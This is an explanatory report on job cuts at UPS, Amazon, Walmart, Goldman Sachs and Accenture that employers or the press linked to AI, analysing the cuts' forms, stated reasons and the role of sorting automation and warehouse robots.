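# AI-linked workforce cuts beyond the tech industry: UPS, Amazon, Walmart, Goldman Sachs and Accenture

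## What an AI-linked workforce cut is, and what five employers announced

An AI-linked workforce cut is any reduction in jobs, or limit on hiring, that the employer, the press or commentators connect with artificial intelligence. Between September 2025 and May 2026, five large employers announced such cuts: the parcel carrier UPS, the retailers Amazon and Walmart, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the consultancy Accenture. None is a software company in the ordinary sense, though Accenture and Amazon come close. Accenture relies largely on technology projects for its income, and Amazon runs a cloud-computing business. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) reports that Amazon's October 2025 layoffs also affected that business.

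Most figures in news about AI-linked workforce cuts are for announced cuts, meaning job reductions an employer says it plans. The actual cuts may be smaller, come later or never happen.

### Layoffs, attrition, buyouts and hiring restraint

In a layoff, the employer abolishes a job and dismisses the person who holds it. Some of the people counted in an announced layoff may still stay with the company. In October 2025, Amazon gave most affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. It offered severance pay, health insurance and help finding work elsewhere to those who found nothing or preferred not to look.

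Attrition shrinks a workforce when an employer doesn't replace people who resign or retire. A very large company can cut many jobs this way. UPS had about 490,000 employees at the end of 2024. If one in ten left in a year (a round number for illustration, not UPS's actual rate), the company could cut 30,000 jobs without dismissing anyone and would still need to hire 19,000 people to fill the other vacancies.

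An employer can speed up attrition with a voluntary buyout, which offers employees money to resign. On its January 2026 earnings call, UPS said it expected to cut up to 30,000 operational positions during the year through attrition and a second buyout for full-time drivers, which it called a "voluntary separation program".

Hiring restraint means holding headcount flat, or slowing its growth, without dismissing anyone. It hurts applicants who never get an offer, and they are very hard to count. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Walmart would take this approach, keeping headcount flat for the time being even as AI changed every job.

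Walmart's May 2026 announcement fits none of these neatly. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company was laying off or relocating about 1,000 corporate employees, according to Axios' *Walmart to lay off, relocate employees* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Walmart had asked many of them to move to its Arkansas headquarters or its Northern California offices. Those who can't move will probably lose their jobs, so the number of departures depends on decisions that staff had yet to make. Walmart's spokesperson did not answer when Axios asked how many layoffs and relocations the company was planning.

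Press coverage often groups these different kinds of cuts together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column on how an "AI job apocalypse" might unfold, listed Amazon's 14,000 layoffs alongside plans by JPMorgan and Walmart to slow hiring, and added, "All cited AI." Statistics can have the same problem. The Challenger count is a monthly tally of announced US job cuts, by industry and stated reason, from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Its total for January 2026 was 108,435, according to Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026), and almost half came from Amazon, UPS and the chemical maker Dow. UPS alone planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs, which would be more than a quarter of the total, through unfilled vacancies and buyouts.

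### Which technology, and who names it

Automation means using machines or software to do work that people did. It includes sorting equipment and warehouse robots, as well as generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images and can do parts of office work. Warehouse machinery and generative AI tend to affect different people. A conveyor system with scanners replaces someone who lifts and sorts parcels, while a language model is more likely to take over some of a clerk's or an analyst's tasks.

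UPS described both automation and AI on the same call. It had installed automation in 57 buildings during 2025, and it expected the share of US volume passing through automated facilities to rise from 66.5% to 68% by the end of 2026. It had also used AI in customs brokerage, the paperwork that gets goods across a border. The jobs it planned to cut were operational, and FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* called them frontline jobs. If technology contributed to the cut at all, sorting machinery is therefore a much more plausible influence than a chatbot.

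In Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Julie Sweet uses "advanced AI" to mean generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and physical AI (such as robots). The term excludes older "classical" AI, such as the statistical models that companies have long used for forecasting.

An AI-cited cut is an announced job cut for which the employer itself names AI as a reason. AI-linked cuts are a much broader class that also includes cuts only a journalist or commentator has connected to AI. Amazon announced one of each within three months. In the October 2025 message to staff, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and gave it as a reason to organize "more leanly". Her January message, in which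 Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 further cuts, has the same language about layers, ownership and bureaucracy but does not mention AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the second round alongside Amazon's stated plan to replace corporate workers with generative AI and the shrinking of a workforce that had grown sharply during the pandemic. The January cut is therefore AI-linked but not AI-cited, even though Galetti presented it as the remainder of the October one.

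A Walmart spokesperson went further and denied that AI had taken the jobs, attributing the May 2026 changes to a corporate restructuring (Retail TouchPoints, *Walmart to Lay Off or Relocate 1,000 Corporate Jobs*, 2026). Six weeks later, Abdullahi (2026) still named Walmart in the headline of *2026 Layoffs Tracker* as one of four companies leading "AI-Driven Job Cuts".

### The five announcements compared

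The table's entries for UPS, Amazon and Accenture come from what the companies told their staff or investors. Walmart's entry, including the number of jobs, comes from press reports that followed a staff memo of May 12, 2026. The Goldman Sachs entry comes from a staff memo described in *Goldman tells staff it will cut more jobs as AI saves costs* (Gillespie, 2025) and *Goldman Sachs eyes layoffs and hiring slowdown amid AI push, memo shows* (Reuters, 2025).

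| Employer | Date | Number of jobs | Share of workforce | Form | Reason the employer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | January 2026 | Up to 30,000 in 2026, after 48,000 in 2025 | About 6% for 2026 (30,000 of 490,000) | Attrition, and buyouts for full-time drivers | Fewer Amazon parcels in the network |
| Amazon, first round | October 28, 2025 | About 14,000 | 4% of 350,000 corporate staff; 0.9% of all 1.5 million | Layoffs, after 90 days to find another internal role | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy, money for the "biggest bets"; AI as a reason to be leaner |
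| Amazon, second round | January 28, 2026 | About 16,000 | 4.6% of corporate staff; 1.1% of all | Same as the first round | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy; no mention of AI |
| Walmart | May 12, 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.05% of 2.1 million | Layoffs and relocations, in undisclosed proportions | Duplicate roles after a merger of technology teams; AI denied as the cause |
| Goldman Sachs | October 14, 2025 | No number given | Unknown; total headcount was 48,300 | "Limited reduction in roles", plus hiring restraint | Efficiency, including gains expected from AI |
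| Accenture | September 25, 2025 | About 12,000 (net fall over one quarter) | 1.5% of 791,000 | Layoffs with severance | Staff it could not retrain in the skills it needs, as it reorganizes around AI |

The employers' figures measure different things. Amazon's 14,000 was an "overall reduction", net of hiring elsewhere in the company, while its 16,000 in January was the number of roles affected. UPS's 48,000 for 2025 includes 15,000 fewer seasonal positions than the year before, so about 33,000 were year-round jobs. Accenture's 12,000 is the drop in its headcount from 791,000 in one quarter to 779,000 in the next, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Accenture Announces Over 11,000 Job Cuts Amid AI-Driven Restructuring*. Because Accenture is always hiring and some people resign, it could have dismissed more or fewer than 12,000.

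The relative size of a cut also depends on whether it is measured against the whole company or only the staff at risk. Dabo (2025) put Amazon's corporate staff at about 350,000 out of more than 1.5 million employees worldwide, and did not expect the October cut to affect warehouse and logistics workers. As a share of corporate staff, that cut was more than four times as large as it was as a share of the whole workforce. Walmart's 0.05% figure likewise doesn't show how the change affected the technology and product divisions, where all of it fell.

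Three of the six entries are AI-cited: Amazon's first round, Goldman Sachs and Accenture. Accenture's link to AI is the loosest, because Sweet cited skills when she described the departures, and AI comes from the plan around them. Those three entries total roughly 26,000 jobs, plus an unstated number at Goldman. The other three (UPS in 2026, Amazon's second round and Walmart) total about 47,000. Most of this AI-linked total therefore comes from cuts for which the employer either gave another reason or denied that AI was the cause.

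Two of the three announcements that cited AI also came with a forecast of headcount growth. Goldman expected to end 2025 with more people than it started with, and had added about 1,800 by the end of September. Accenture expected to increase its headcount in the following fiscal year, including in the United States and Europe. Separately from its AI plan, Goldman dismisses staff for poor performance every year. Reuters puts the usual target at 3% to 5% of headcount, or about 1,400 to 2,300 of the roughly 46,500 people the bank employed at the start of 2025. That is a larger share of headcount than Accenture's net fall.

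### Four parts AI can play in a cut

By May 2026, some commentators thought the wholesale replacement of workers had begun. Robert Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, wrote in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Already Happening* that AI had replaced many of the 30,000 jobs cut at Amazon. The columnist B. S. Dara announced an age of "structural human replacement" in *The Age of Human Replacement Has Already Begun*.

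That is right only if AI has taken over the work, which is just one of its possible roles in a cut. For each employer, the question is whether AI did the work, was expected to do it, competed with payroll for money, or was only mentioned.

If AI did the work, a system was already performing the tasks when the people left, and output should have held up without them. Of the five employers' announcements, the closest example is customs brokerage at UPS. The company used AI and new brokerage software to process nearly 90% of cross-border transactions digitally, while daily customs entries in the United States rose by more than 300%. But UPS did not attribute any of its job reductions to this change, and an office that handles far more entries with the same staff has avoided hiring rather than cut jobs.

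An employer can also cut jobs, or stop hiring, before the technology is ready. In June 2025, four months before Amazon's first round of layoffs, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, signaled that the company's staff would probably shrink as AI took on tasks that people normally handle. Goldman's leaders wrote that the bank was "still in the early innings" of working out where AI could best be used, and they called AI's introduction in areas such as lending and regulatory reporting a "multiyear effort". Such a cut relies on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the employer has to hire again or ask more of those who stayed.

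AI can also lead to job cuts without saving any labor, because it competes with payroll for money. A company that wants to spend heavily on data centers and chips may cut payroll to help fund them. Chapman (2025), in *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market*, described the October layoffs in roughly this way, with Amazon increasing its spending on AI while cutting costs elsewhere. Galetti wrote in the message about shifting resources to the "biggest bets," which is at least consistent with this account, but did not specify which bets.

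In the remaining case, the employer would have made the cut for the same reasons even if nobody had brought up AI. Walmart's cut belongs here if, as its spokesperson said, it removed duplicate roles left by merging three technology organizations into one. People outside Walmart brought up AI. Employers that themselves blame AI for cuts with other main causes are said to be AI-washing.

These answers can overlap. Amazon's first round seems to combine expectation and competition for money, along with a campaign against bureaucracy that Jassy had begun a year earlier. Accenture's cuts are harder to classify. AI had changed which skills its clients would pay for, and Sweet said the company was parting with people for whom retraining was "not a viable path". That could be true even if AI had not done any of those people's jobs. Accenture planned to reinvest the savings in its staff and its business.

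## UPS: fewer Amazon parcels, closed buildings and automated sorting

UPS announced by far the largest of these cuts, and its executives told investors in some detail how it would eliminate the jobs. The company was giving up about half of the parcels it carried for Amazon, its biggest customer. With fewer parcels, it needed fewer hours of work, then fewer positions, and finally fewer buildings. It also sent more of the remaining parcels through automated sites. The Challenger count lists the cuts under "contract loss".

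### Why UPS gave up half of Amazon's parcels

UPS wanted to carry fewer Amazon parcels. Early in 2025, it reached an agreement to reduce Amazon's volume in its network by more than 50% by June 2026, compared with 2024. About 60% of the Amazon business was losing money, according to FreightWaves. The losses came mainly from parcels sent from Amazon's own warehouses. Returns and parcels from independent retailers that sell on Amazon's site paid better. PortCalls' *UPS to slash 30,000 jobs, shut down 24 facilities in 2026* (2026) points out that Amazon had also become a competitor by building up its own delivery service.

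UPS called the plan a "glide down" and spread it over six quarters. Amazon's volume fell 13% from a year earlier in the first half of 2025 and 21.2% in the third quarter, according to a call transcript from the financial site AlphaStreet. By the end of 2025 UPS had removed about a million Amazon parcels a day, and it planned to remove another million in 2026. Together, those cuts equal about 9% of the 22.4 million packages a day it delivered worldwide in 2024.

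UPS's US daily volume fell 8.6% in 2025, partly because it carried fewer Amazon parcels and partly because it turned away other low-priced e-commerce parcels, including some from China. After a year of these reductions, Amazon still brought in 10.6% of UPS's revenue, or about $9.4 billion, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator.

### From fewer parcels to closed buildings

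On the January 2026 earnings call, UPS chief financial officer Brian Dykes divided the savings into three types of cost, which roughly follow the order of events.

When a building receives fewer parcels, UPS cuts labor hours first, because managers can shorten a shift or call in fewer people almost at once. It removed 26.9 million hours in 2025. Positions take longer to cut because a sorting shift needs a certain crew even on a quiet day, and UPS can remove many of them only when it cancels a whole shift or merges delivery routes. It ended the year with 48,000 fewer operational positions. Buildings close last, once nearby sites have room for their parcels. UPS closed 195 operations during the year, including daily operations at 93 buildings, 85 of which it shut permanently.

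Chief executive Carol Tomé told analysts that some costs take longer to fall than parcel volume. Some of the job cuts planned for 2026 were therefore probably a response to an earlier drop in parcels.

UPS estimated that these changes saved $3.5 billion in 2025 and aimed to save another $3 billion in 2026. It had originally planned to close 73 buildings and cut about 20,000 jobs. By October 2025 it had cut 34,000 permanent operational jobs, 70% more than the target, as Bloomberg Law's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025) reported.

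In its annual report, UPS describes all 48,000 positions it cut during the year as operational. The total is higher than the October figure of 34,000 because it includes seasonal jobs. UPS also cut about 14,000 positions, mostly in management, under a separate program called Fit to Serve, but these are not part of the 48,000.

The timing doesn't fit either. UPS launched Fit to Serve in response to a weak 2023 and incurred only $47 million of the program's $463 million total cost in 2025. Management headcount fell from nearly 78,000 at the end of 2024 to about 75,000 a year later, so UPS must have cut most of the 14,000 management positions before 2025, unless it was hiring other managers at the same time.

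### The plan for 30,000 more positions

Along with the 30,000 positions, UPS planned to cut about 25 million hours of work in 2026. It had chosen 24 buildings to close in the first half of the year and had another 60 or 70 to assess. Dykes said after the call that the company did not plan layoffs and would rely on attrition and driver buyouts, PortCalls reported.

The hours show how much work was going. Taking a full-time year as 2,080 hours (40 hours a week for 52 weeks):

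- 25,000,000 hours ÷ 30,000 positions = about 830 hours per position
- 25,000,000 hours ÷ 2,080 hours = about 12,000 full-time years

A post of 830 hours a year is about 16 hours a week, which suggests these are part-time jobs. That fits UPS's workforce, where nearly half of the 385,000 hourly employees work part-time. Part-time sorting jobs also tend to have high turnover, which makes the reliance on attrition more believable.

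Positions disappear throughout the year, and a full-time job that ends on July 1 removes only about 1,040 hours in 2026, so the average of 830 hours per position could include quite a few full-time jobs. UPS later settled on 7,500 driver buyouts. If all of those drivers left at midyear, they would account for about 7.8 million hours, leaving roughly 760 hours for each of the other 22,500 positions, some of which could also be full-time. In any case, the cuts remove much less work in 2026 than "30,000 jobs" suggests.

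### What an automated sorting building does

In a conventional parcel building, workers do most of the sorting by eye and hand. Someone unloads a trailer, someone reads each label and puts the parcel on the right belt, and someone else loads it at the other end. An automated building typically works like this:

1. Workers, or in some buildings robotic arms, unload parcels onto a conveyor.
2. The conveyor spaces the parcels out so that machines can deal with them one at a time.
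3. Cameras or laser scanners read the labels, and sensors measure size and weight.
4. Software looks up each destination and assigns the parcel to an outgoing trailer or delivery vehicle.
5. A moving belt, tray or pusher sends the parcel down the matching chute.
6. Workers load it.

Most of the labor saved is in the middle steps, where people used to read labels and choose belts. Loading and unloading still need many workers. None of this automation depends on generative AI, since choosing a chute mostly means looking up an address.

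UPS has also been adding radio-frequency identification (RFID) labels and readers. An RFID label responds to a radio signal, so a reader can register the parcel without anyone pointing a scanner at it. UPS has put readers in all its US delivery vans, which helps catch parcels loaded into the wrong van. By January 2026, its 5,500 stores were sending out 1.3 million RFID-labeled packages a day.

At that point UPS had 127 automated buildings and planned to add 24 during the year. Tomé said that a parcel cost 28% less to process in an automated building than in a conventional one. Automated buildings handled 68.5% of US volume by the end of June 2026, up from 64% a year earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UPS Completes Amazon Pullback, Turns Focus to Higher-Value B2B Freight* (2026). That was already above the company's year-end goal of 68%.

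Building closures and automation reinforce each other. Nando Cesarone, another UPS executive, described a "cascading effect" in which the company closes older, labor-intensive sites and moves their parcels to an automated one. The automated site has room because UPS is handling fewer Amazon parcels, and its faster machinery allows it to replace several older buildings.

### How much of the cut came from machines

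As a rough test, if machines had been replacing people faster than parcel volume was falling, UPS should have delivered more parcels per employee. In 2024 it delivered 22.4 million packages a day with about 490,000 employees, or 46 each. In 2025 it delivered 20.8 million a day with about 460,000, or 45 each.

Other changes at UPS in 2025 could hide some of the gains from automation. The company took over the final delivery of an economy service, Ground Saver, from the US Postal Service, which gave UPS drivers more stops to make. Cesarone said that delivery activity rose 4.4% in December even though volume was down. UPS also bought two healthcare logistics companies, which added staff.

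If every parcel that moved to an automated building became 28% cheaper to process, the rise in the share of parcels in those buildings from 64% to 68.5% lowered the average processing cost by about 1.5%. That is small compared with an 8.6% fall in volume. By the same calculation, all the automation UPS has installed to date would put the average cost about 19% below that of a network with no automation. Both estimates are crude, because automated buildings may also be newer, larger or better placed than the old ones, and labor is only part of the cost.

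UPS, however, was already automating its network and merging sorting operations before it decided to shed Amazon's parcels. Its 2023 contract with the Teamsters union had raised wages sharply at the start, which made labor-saving machinery more attractive. Dykes told analysts that the company had set out to build a network that needed less labor, and that the results were visible in 2024, before the Amazon reduction began. I take this as a sign that UPS would have cut some of these jobs anyway, only more slowly.

 

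In January 2026 the Postal Service resumed delivering some Ground Saver parcels, using software to select which ones UPS hands over. UPS needs fewer drivers as a result, but postal workers now make those deliveries. UPS also does not appear to have cut payroll to pay for technology, since it planned to lower its capital spending from $3.7 billion in 2025 to about $3 billion in 2026.

FedEx, UPS's main US rival, has also been consolidating. It long ran separate networks for express and ground parcels, often with two vans serving the same street, and has been merging them under a program called Network 2.0. FedEx is removing duplicate buildings and routes, while UPS is shrinking to fit a smaller volume. Their financial motives are much the same. Reuters' *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026) describes both companies as under pressure from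 investors to improve margins by concentrating on higher-value shipments.

### Where UPS credited AI

Tomé did once connect AI with job cuts. In early 2024, when UPS announced the management layoffs that became part of Fit to Serve, she said that new technologies including AI had helped make them possible. According to Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, her example was that machine learning let salespeople put together proposals without consulting pricing experts. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs on the earnings call.

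The example plausibly shows software taking over part of an office job. If a salesperson can get a price from a model, the company needs fewer specialists to answer questions about prices. But Tomé did not say how many jobs were affected, and UPS's annual report attributes Fit to Serve to a weak economy and to customers who took their parcels elsewhere during the 2023 labor negotiations. The program was aimed at managers, so the example is weak evidence about the drivers and package handlers whose positions UPS cut later.

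### The Teamsters' response

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters represents most of those drivers and handlers. When UPS announced its first 20,000 cuts in April 2025, the union's president, Sean O'Brien, said the union would not stand in the way of cuts to corporate management. But he said the contract obliged UPS to create 30,000 union jobs, and he promised "a hell of a fight" if the company went after existing ones, according to a Teamsters statement (2025).

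UPS and the Teamsters fought mostly over buyouts. An estimated 2,000 drivers took the first one in 2025, which cost UPS $175 million, and about 90% of them left on August 31, Supply Chain Dive reported. The union sued in February 2026, when UPS was preparing a second, broader offer called the Driver Choice Program. It argued that UPS had to bargain with the union over such an offer rather than make it directly to drivers, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters union sues UPS to block delivery driver buyouts*. UPS replied that it had been discussing the plan with the union since early January.

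In March, UPS withdrew the buyout offer in 13 central states, where it employs more than 68,000 Teamsters. O'Brien took this as an admission that the buyouts were illegal. The Teamsters (2026) also objected to the terms, which required drivers to promise never to work for UPS again in exchange for a lump sum.

UPS and the Teamsters settled in April. UPS could buy out up to 7,500 drivers nationwide, chosen by seniority, but could offer no further severance program until the contract expires in 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026). Tomé said the program was "oversubscribed" and that UPS had turned some applicants down, though the cap must have contributed to that. Until 2028, any further cut in full-time drivers will have to come from attrition or layoffs.

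### What had happened by October 2026

UPS finished cutting the number of Amazon parcels it handles on schedule in June. The table compares its January plan with what it had reported by the time of its third-quarter results.

| Measure | Result for 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Reported by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon parcels removed per day | About 1 million | Another 1 million | Complete: about 2 million in total |
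| Labor hours removed | 26.9 million | About 25 million | 50 million expected over the two years |
| Operational positions removed | 48,000, including 15,000 seasonal | Up to 30,000 | Nearly 78,000 expected over the two years |
| Buildings closed | 93 | 24 in the first half, more under review | Nearly 150 expected over the two years |
| Savings | $3.5 billion | $3 billion | On track |
| Share of US volume in automated sites | 66.5% at year-end | 68% by year-end | 68.5% at the end of June |

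The two-year totals come from Dykes's remarks in July, quoted by Supply Chain Dive, and include cuts that UPS still expected to make by December. In April, Dykes said that UPS had nearly 25,000 fewer operational jobs than a year earlier, according to AJC's *UPS sees profit revenue decline but promises inflection ahead in 2026* (2026). By July, the twelve-month figure was 30,000. Both twelve-month figures include jobs that UPS cut in the second half of 2025, so neither is evidence that it had completed the cuts planned for 2026.

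About 80% of the drivers who accepted buyouts had left by the end of June, Distribution Strategy Group reported. UPS recorded an after-tax charge of $891 million for the quarter, mainly for the buyout program, according to Post & Parcel's *UPS* (2026). If drivers took all 7,500 places, the charge works out to at most about $119,000 per driver.

Total headcount is less certain. Yamanouchi (2026), in *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*, put it at about 460,000 in October, the same number UPS gave for the end of 2025. This is most likely the old figure, and the effect of the 2026 cuts won't be clear until the next annual report.

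UPS's third-quarter revenue rose 6.7% to nearly $22.9 billion even though it carried fewer packages, because it charged more for each one. Its adjusted operating margin on US parcels rose from 6.4% to 7%, Reuters reported. Net income still fell 11.3%, which Yamanouchi attributed to the supply chain management business.

UPS was also hiring again for the holidays, seeking 100,000 seasonal workers in the United States to help with an extra 4 million parcels a day (Estrada, 2026, *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter*). That is one new worker for every 40 extra daily parcels, close to the company's year-round ratio of 45 per employee. Tomé called the company's network the most automated in its history, but UPS still planned to handle the surge largely by hiring.

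Automation may affect jobs more from now on. Volume from small and midsize US businesses grew 3.7% in the quarter, and Tomé expects the new network to handle growth more cheaply than the old one. If she is right, UPS will carry more parcels without refilling many of the positions it cut.

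## Amazon and Walmart: office cuts, flat headcount and warehouse automation

UPS shrank because it gave up Amazon's parcels, but Amazon's revenue was growing 13% a year when it announced the first of two big rounds of layoffs, both among office staff. In its warehouses, Amazon planned to install robots so that it would need to hire fewer people later. Walmart, the only private US employer larger than Amazon, expects to keep its total headcount flat for about three years while its sales rise. It has also cut or moved corporate staff three springs in a row.

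### Amazon's 30,000 office jobs

Amazon cut about 14,000 roles in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026. Together, these cuts equal 8.6% of its roughly 350,000 office staff and 1.9% of its whole workforce, which Fortune (2025) put at about 1.56 million. Amazon had also cut 27,000 corporate jobs in stages in 2023.

Amazon's two recent rounds of job cuts look like a single plan. Hours before Amazon published the October memo, Reuters reported that the company might cut as many as 30,000 jobs, according to Briefly's *'The world is changing'* (2025). In January, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of personnel, wrote that some teams had finished their changes in October while others "did not complete that work until now".

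Severance costs are weaker evidence. Amazon took a $1.8 billion charge related to the layoffs in the quarter it reported at the end of October, according to GeekWire. That is about $129,000 per role for 14,000 roles, or $60,000 per role for 30,000. Both figures are plausible for well-paid office staff, so the charge could have covered a second round that Amazon already had in mind.

If it was one plan, the main reasons probably didn't change between October and January. Galetti named AI only in October, which probably reflects how she wrote the two messages more than what AI was doing at Amazon.

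Amazon also had a lot of earlier growth to undo. Its corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to figures from The Information that GeekWire cites. If the 2022 headcount was close to the 2025 figure of 350,000, Amazon had added roughly 230,000 office staff in five years. The cuts of 2023, 2025 and 2026 total about a quarter of that increase.

### What Jassy said about AI

In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff that generative AI would probably reduce Amazon's office workforce. Two days after the October layoffs, he told analysts that AI had not really caused them. The table lists these statements alongside those of other Amazon representatives.

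| Date | Speaker | On AI | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17, 2025 | Jassy, to staff | Efficiency gains will "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years | Moving faster, with leaner teams |
| October 28, 2025 | Galetti, to staff | AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon must be leaner | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy |
| October 30, 2025 | Jassy, to analysts | "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" | Culture, after years of rapid growth |
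| January 28, 2026 | Galetti, to staff | No mention | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy |
| December 2, 2026 | Brad Glasser, spokesperson, on a smaller round | No mention | A team structure better suited to priorities |

Jassy's two statements conflict less than they first appear to. In his June message, he forecast that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and admitted that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out". The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary in January, that Amazon plans to use generative AI to replace corporate workers, is much blunter than what he wrote. On the October call, he was explaining one round of layoffs, and his words "not right now, at least", quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025), are consistent with that forecast.

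Galetti's October message is harder to reconcile with his denial, since she did give AI as a reason to have fewer layers. But her argument was that AI was letting companies bring out new things faster, so Amazon had to make decisions faster to compete. That could be true even if AI had not taken over any tasks from the people who left. Jassy made a similar argument on the call when he said that "the technology transformation happening right now" made it more important to be lean and flat.

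Managers who read in June that AI would shrink the office workforce, and that they should get more done with "scrappier teams", may have cut deeper in October than they otherwise would have. Jassy's denial doesn't rule this out, because he could sincerely describe the cuts as cultural even if some of his managers were counting on software that Amazon had not finished building.

In June 2025, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy described the company as "at the relative beginning" with generative AI. It had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually build. Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with the technology and was using it to write product pages.

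Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave an explanation similar to Jassy's second one. The Yeshiva World's *MORE AMAZON LAYOFFS* reports that Bezos recently attributed the staff cuts to rapid hiring during the pandemic, when shoppers moved online.

### How removing managers saves jobs

On the October call Jassy said that fast growth had given Amazon extra layers of management, which slowed decisions and weakened the "ownership" of the people doing the actual work. He was thinking mainly of easily reversed choices, which Amazon calls two-way door decisions, a phrase Bezos popularized. The team closest to the problem should be able to make these decisions quickly without asking several managers first.

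A company can cut management jobs by having each manager supervise more people. Suppose 4,096 people do the underlying work and each manager supervises eight people. The company needs 512 team managers, 64 managers above them, 8 above those and one at the top, for a total of 585 in four layers. If each manager supervised 16 people instead, it would need 256, then 16, then one, for a total of 273 in three layers. That would remove 312 managers, or 6.7% of its staff, without cutting anyone who does the underlying work.

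The calculation shows that a company could cut its office staff nearly as deeply as Amazon did without AI replacing anyone, although the numbers are not Amazon's and doubling every manager's team would be drastic. AI tools that summarize a team's progress might make 16 people easier to supervise, but Jassy's argument was about speed and ownership.

According to AfroTech, the October cuts largely affected middle management, which fits his account. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers in recent years. His account fits less well with the August 2026 layoffs of 121 people in Washington state, 49 of them in one building in Bellevue. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*, found that the 49 included a vice president and senior software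 managers, but also entry-level engineers and applied scientists. Entry-level engineers aren't managers, so Amazon must have had other reasons for at least some of these cuts.

### Warehouse robots and the people Amazon doesn't hire

About a week before the October layoffs, The New York Times published an investigation of Amazon's plans for warehouse robots, based on interviews and internal documents. Picciano, in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, reproduces the article. It gives three targets from inside the company:

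- By 2027, Amazon would avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need.
- By 2033, it would have avoided hiring more than 600,000, while selling twice as many products.
- Eventually, the robotics team wanted to automate 75% of operations.

The 600,000 figure mostly counts future hires that Amazon would not make, rather than current employees. The company employed almost 1.2 million people in the United States, and executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to avoid adding to that number. The figure is the difference between this flat workforce and the one Amazon would otherwise need, apparently about 1.8 million. The headline of Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) is therefore misleading, although the article explains that the 160,000 are avoided hires.

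The same figures imply that Amazon expected to double its sales with only about 50% more people even without the new robots. The difference may come partly from other improvements and partly from jobs that don't grow in proportion to the number of items sold.

Amazon first automated the walking in its warehouses. In 2012 it bought the robot maker Kiva for $775 million, and robots began to carry towers of products to workers who had previously walked miles to reach them. Picking single items from storage is harder to automate because products differ so much in shape. Vulcan, one of Amazon's newer robots, does it with an arm that has a camera and a suction cup. At a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which Amazon opened in 2024 as a model for others, people barely touch an item once it is packaged.

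Amazon's Shreveport warehouse uses about a thousand robots. In 2024 the company employed a quarter fewer workers there than it would have without automation, and it expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The site had about 2,000 employees when the Times wrote about it. If the reduction was still a quarter then, a conventional warehouse with the same output would have had nearly 2,700. More than 160 of the employees were robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, while regular workers started at $19.50. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

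Amazon's robots look cheap compared with wages. By late 2024 the robotics team had brought the cost of its plan below $10 billion and expected savings of $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. A cost of $10 billion works out to $62,500 for each of the 160,000 avoided hires, or about a year and a half of full-time pay at Shreveport's starting wage. This estimate is rough because the budget and the hiring target may not cover the same projects, and the savings may include more than labor.

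Refitting an old warehouse with robots might take jobs from current employees, while opening a new one with fewer workers does not. Amazon had begun refitting its warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, where about 4,000 people worked. An internal analysis projected that the refitted site would handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. With that full reduction, each remaining worker would handle about 57% more items. Amazon planned to shrink the staff through attrition, as UPS did with its sorters, and to rely more on temporary workers. It told the Times that the final headcount could change and that some refitted sites would end up with more employees.

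People who lose out under such a plan are hard to find, but the Times found a 28-year-old man near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's first screening early in 2025 and then could not book the final appointment because there were no slots. He had not seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months, even with a tool that refreshed the hiring page every ten seconds. He didn't know that Amazon planned to gradually reduce the workforce.

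Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the views of one group inside the company and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. That caution is fair, because a robotics team has good reason to promise its board large savings. Amazon also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holidays. This point is weaker, because the company would not say how many of those jobs were permanent, and it could hire that many people and still hire fewer than it would have without robots.

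Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's operations, argued that the company has long spent its savings from automation on new jobs elsewhere, such as at delivery depots in rural areas. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, told the Times that if the plans worked, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator". By the documents' figures, Amazon would be neither, because its US workforce would stay level. Acemoglu's description would fit better if automation went beyond the plan or if other companies copied it, as he expects them to.

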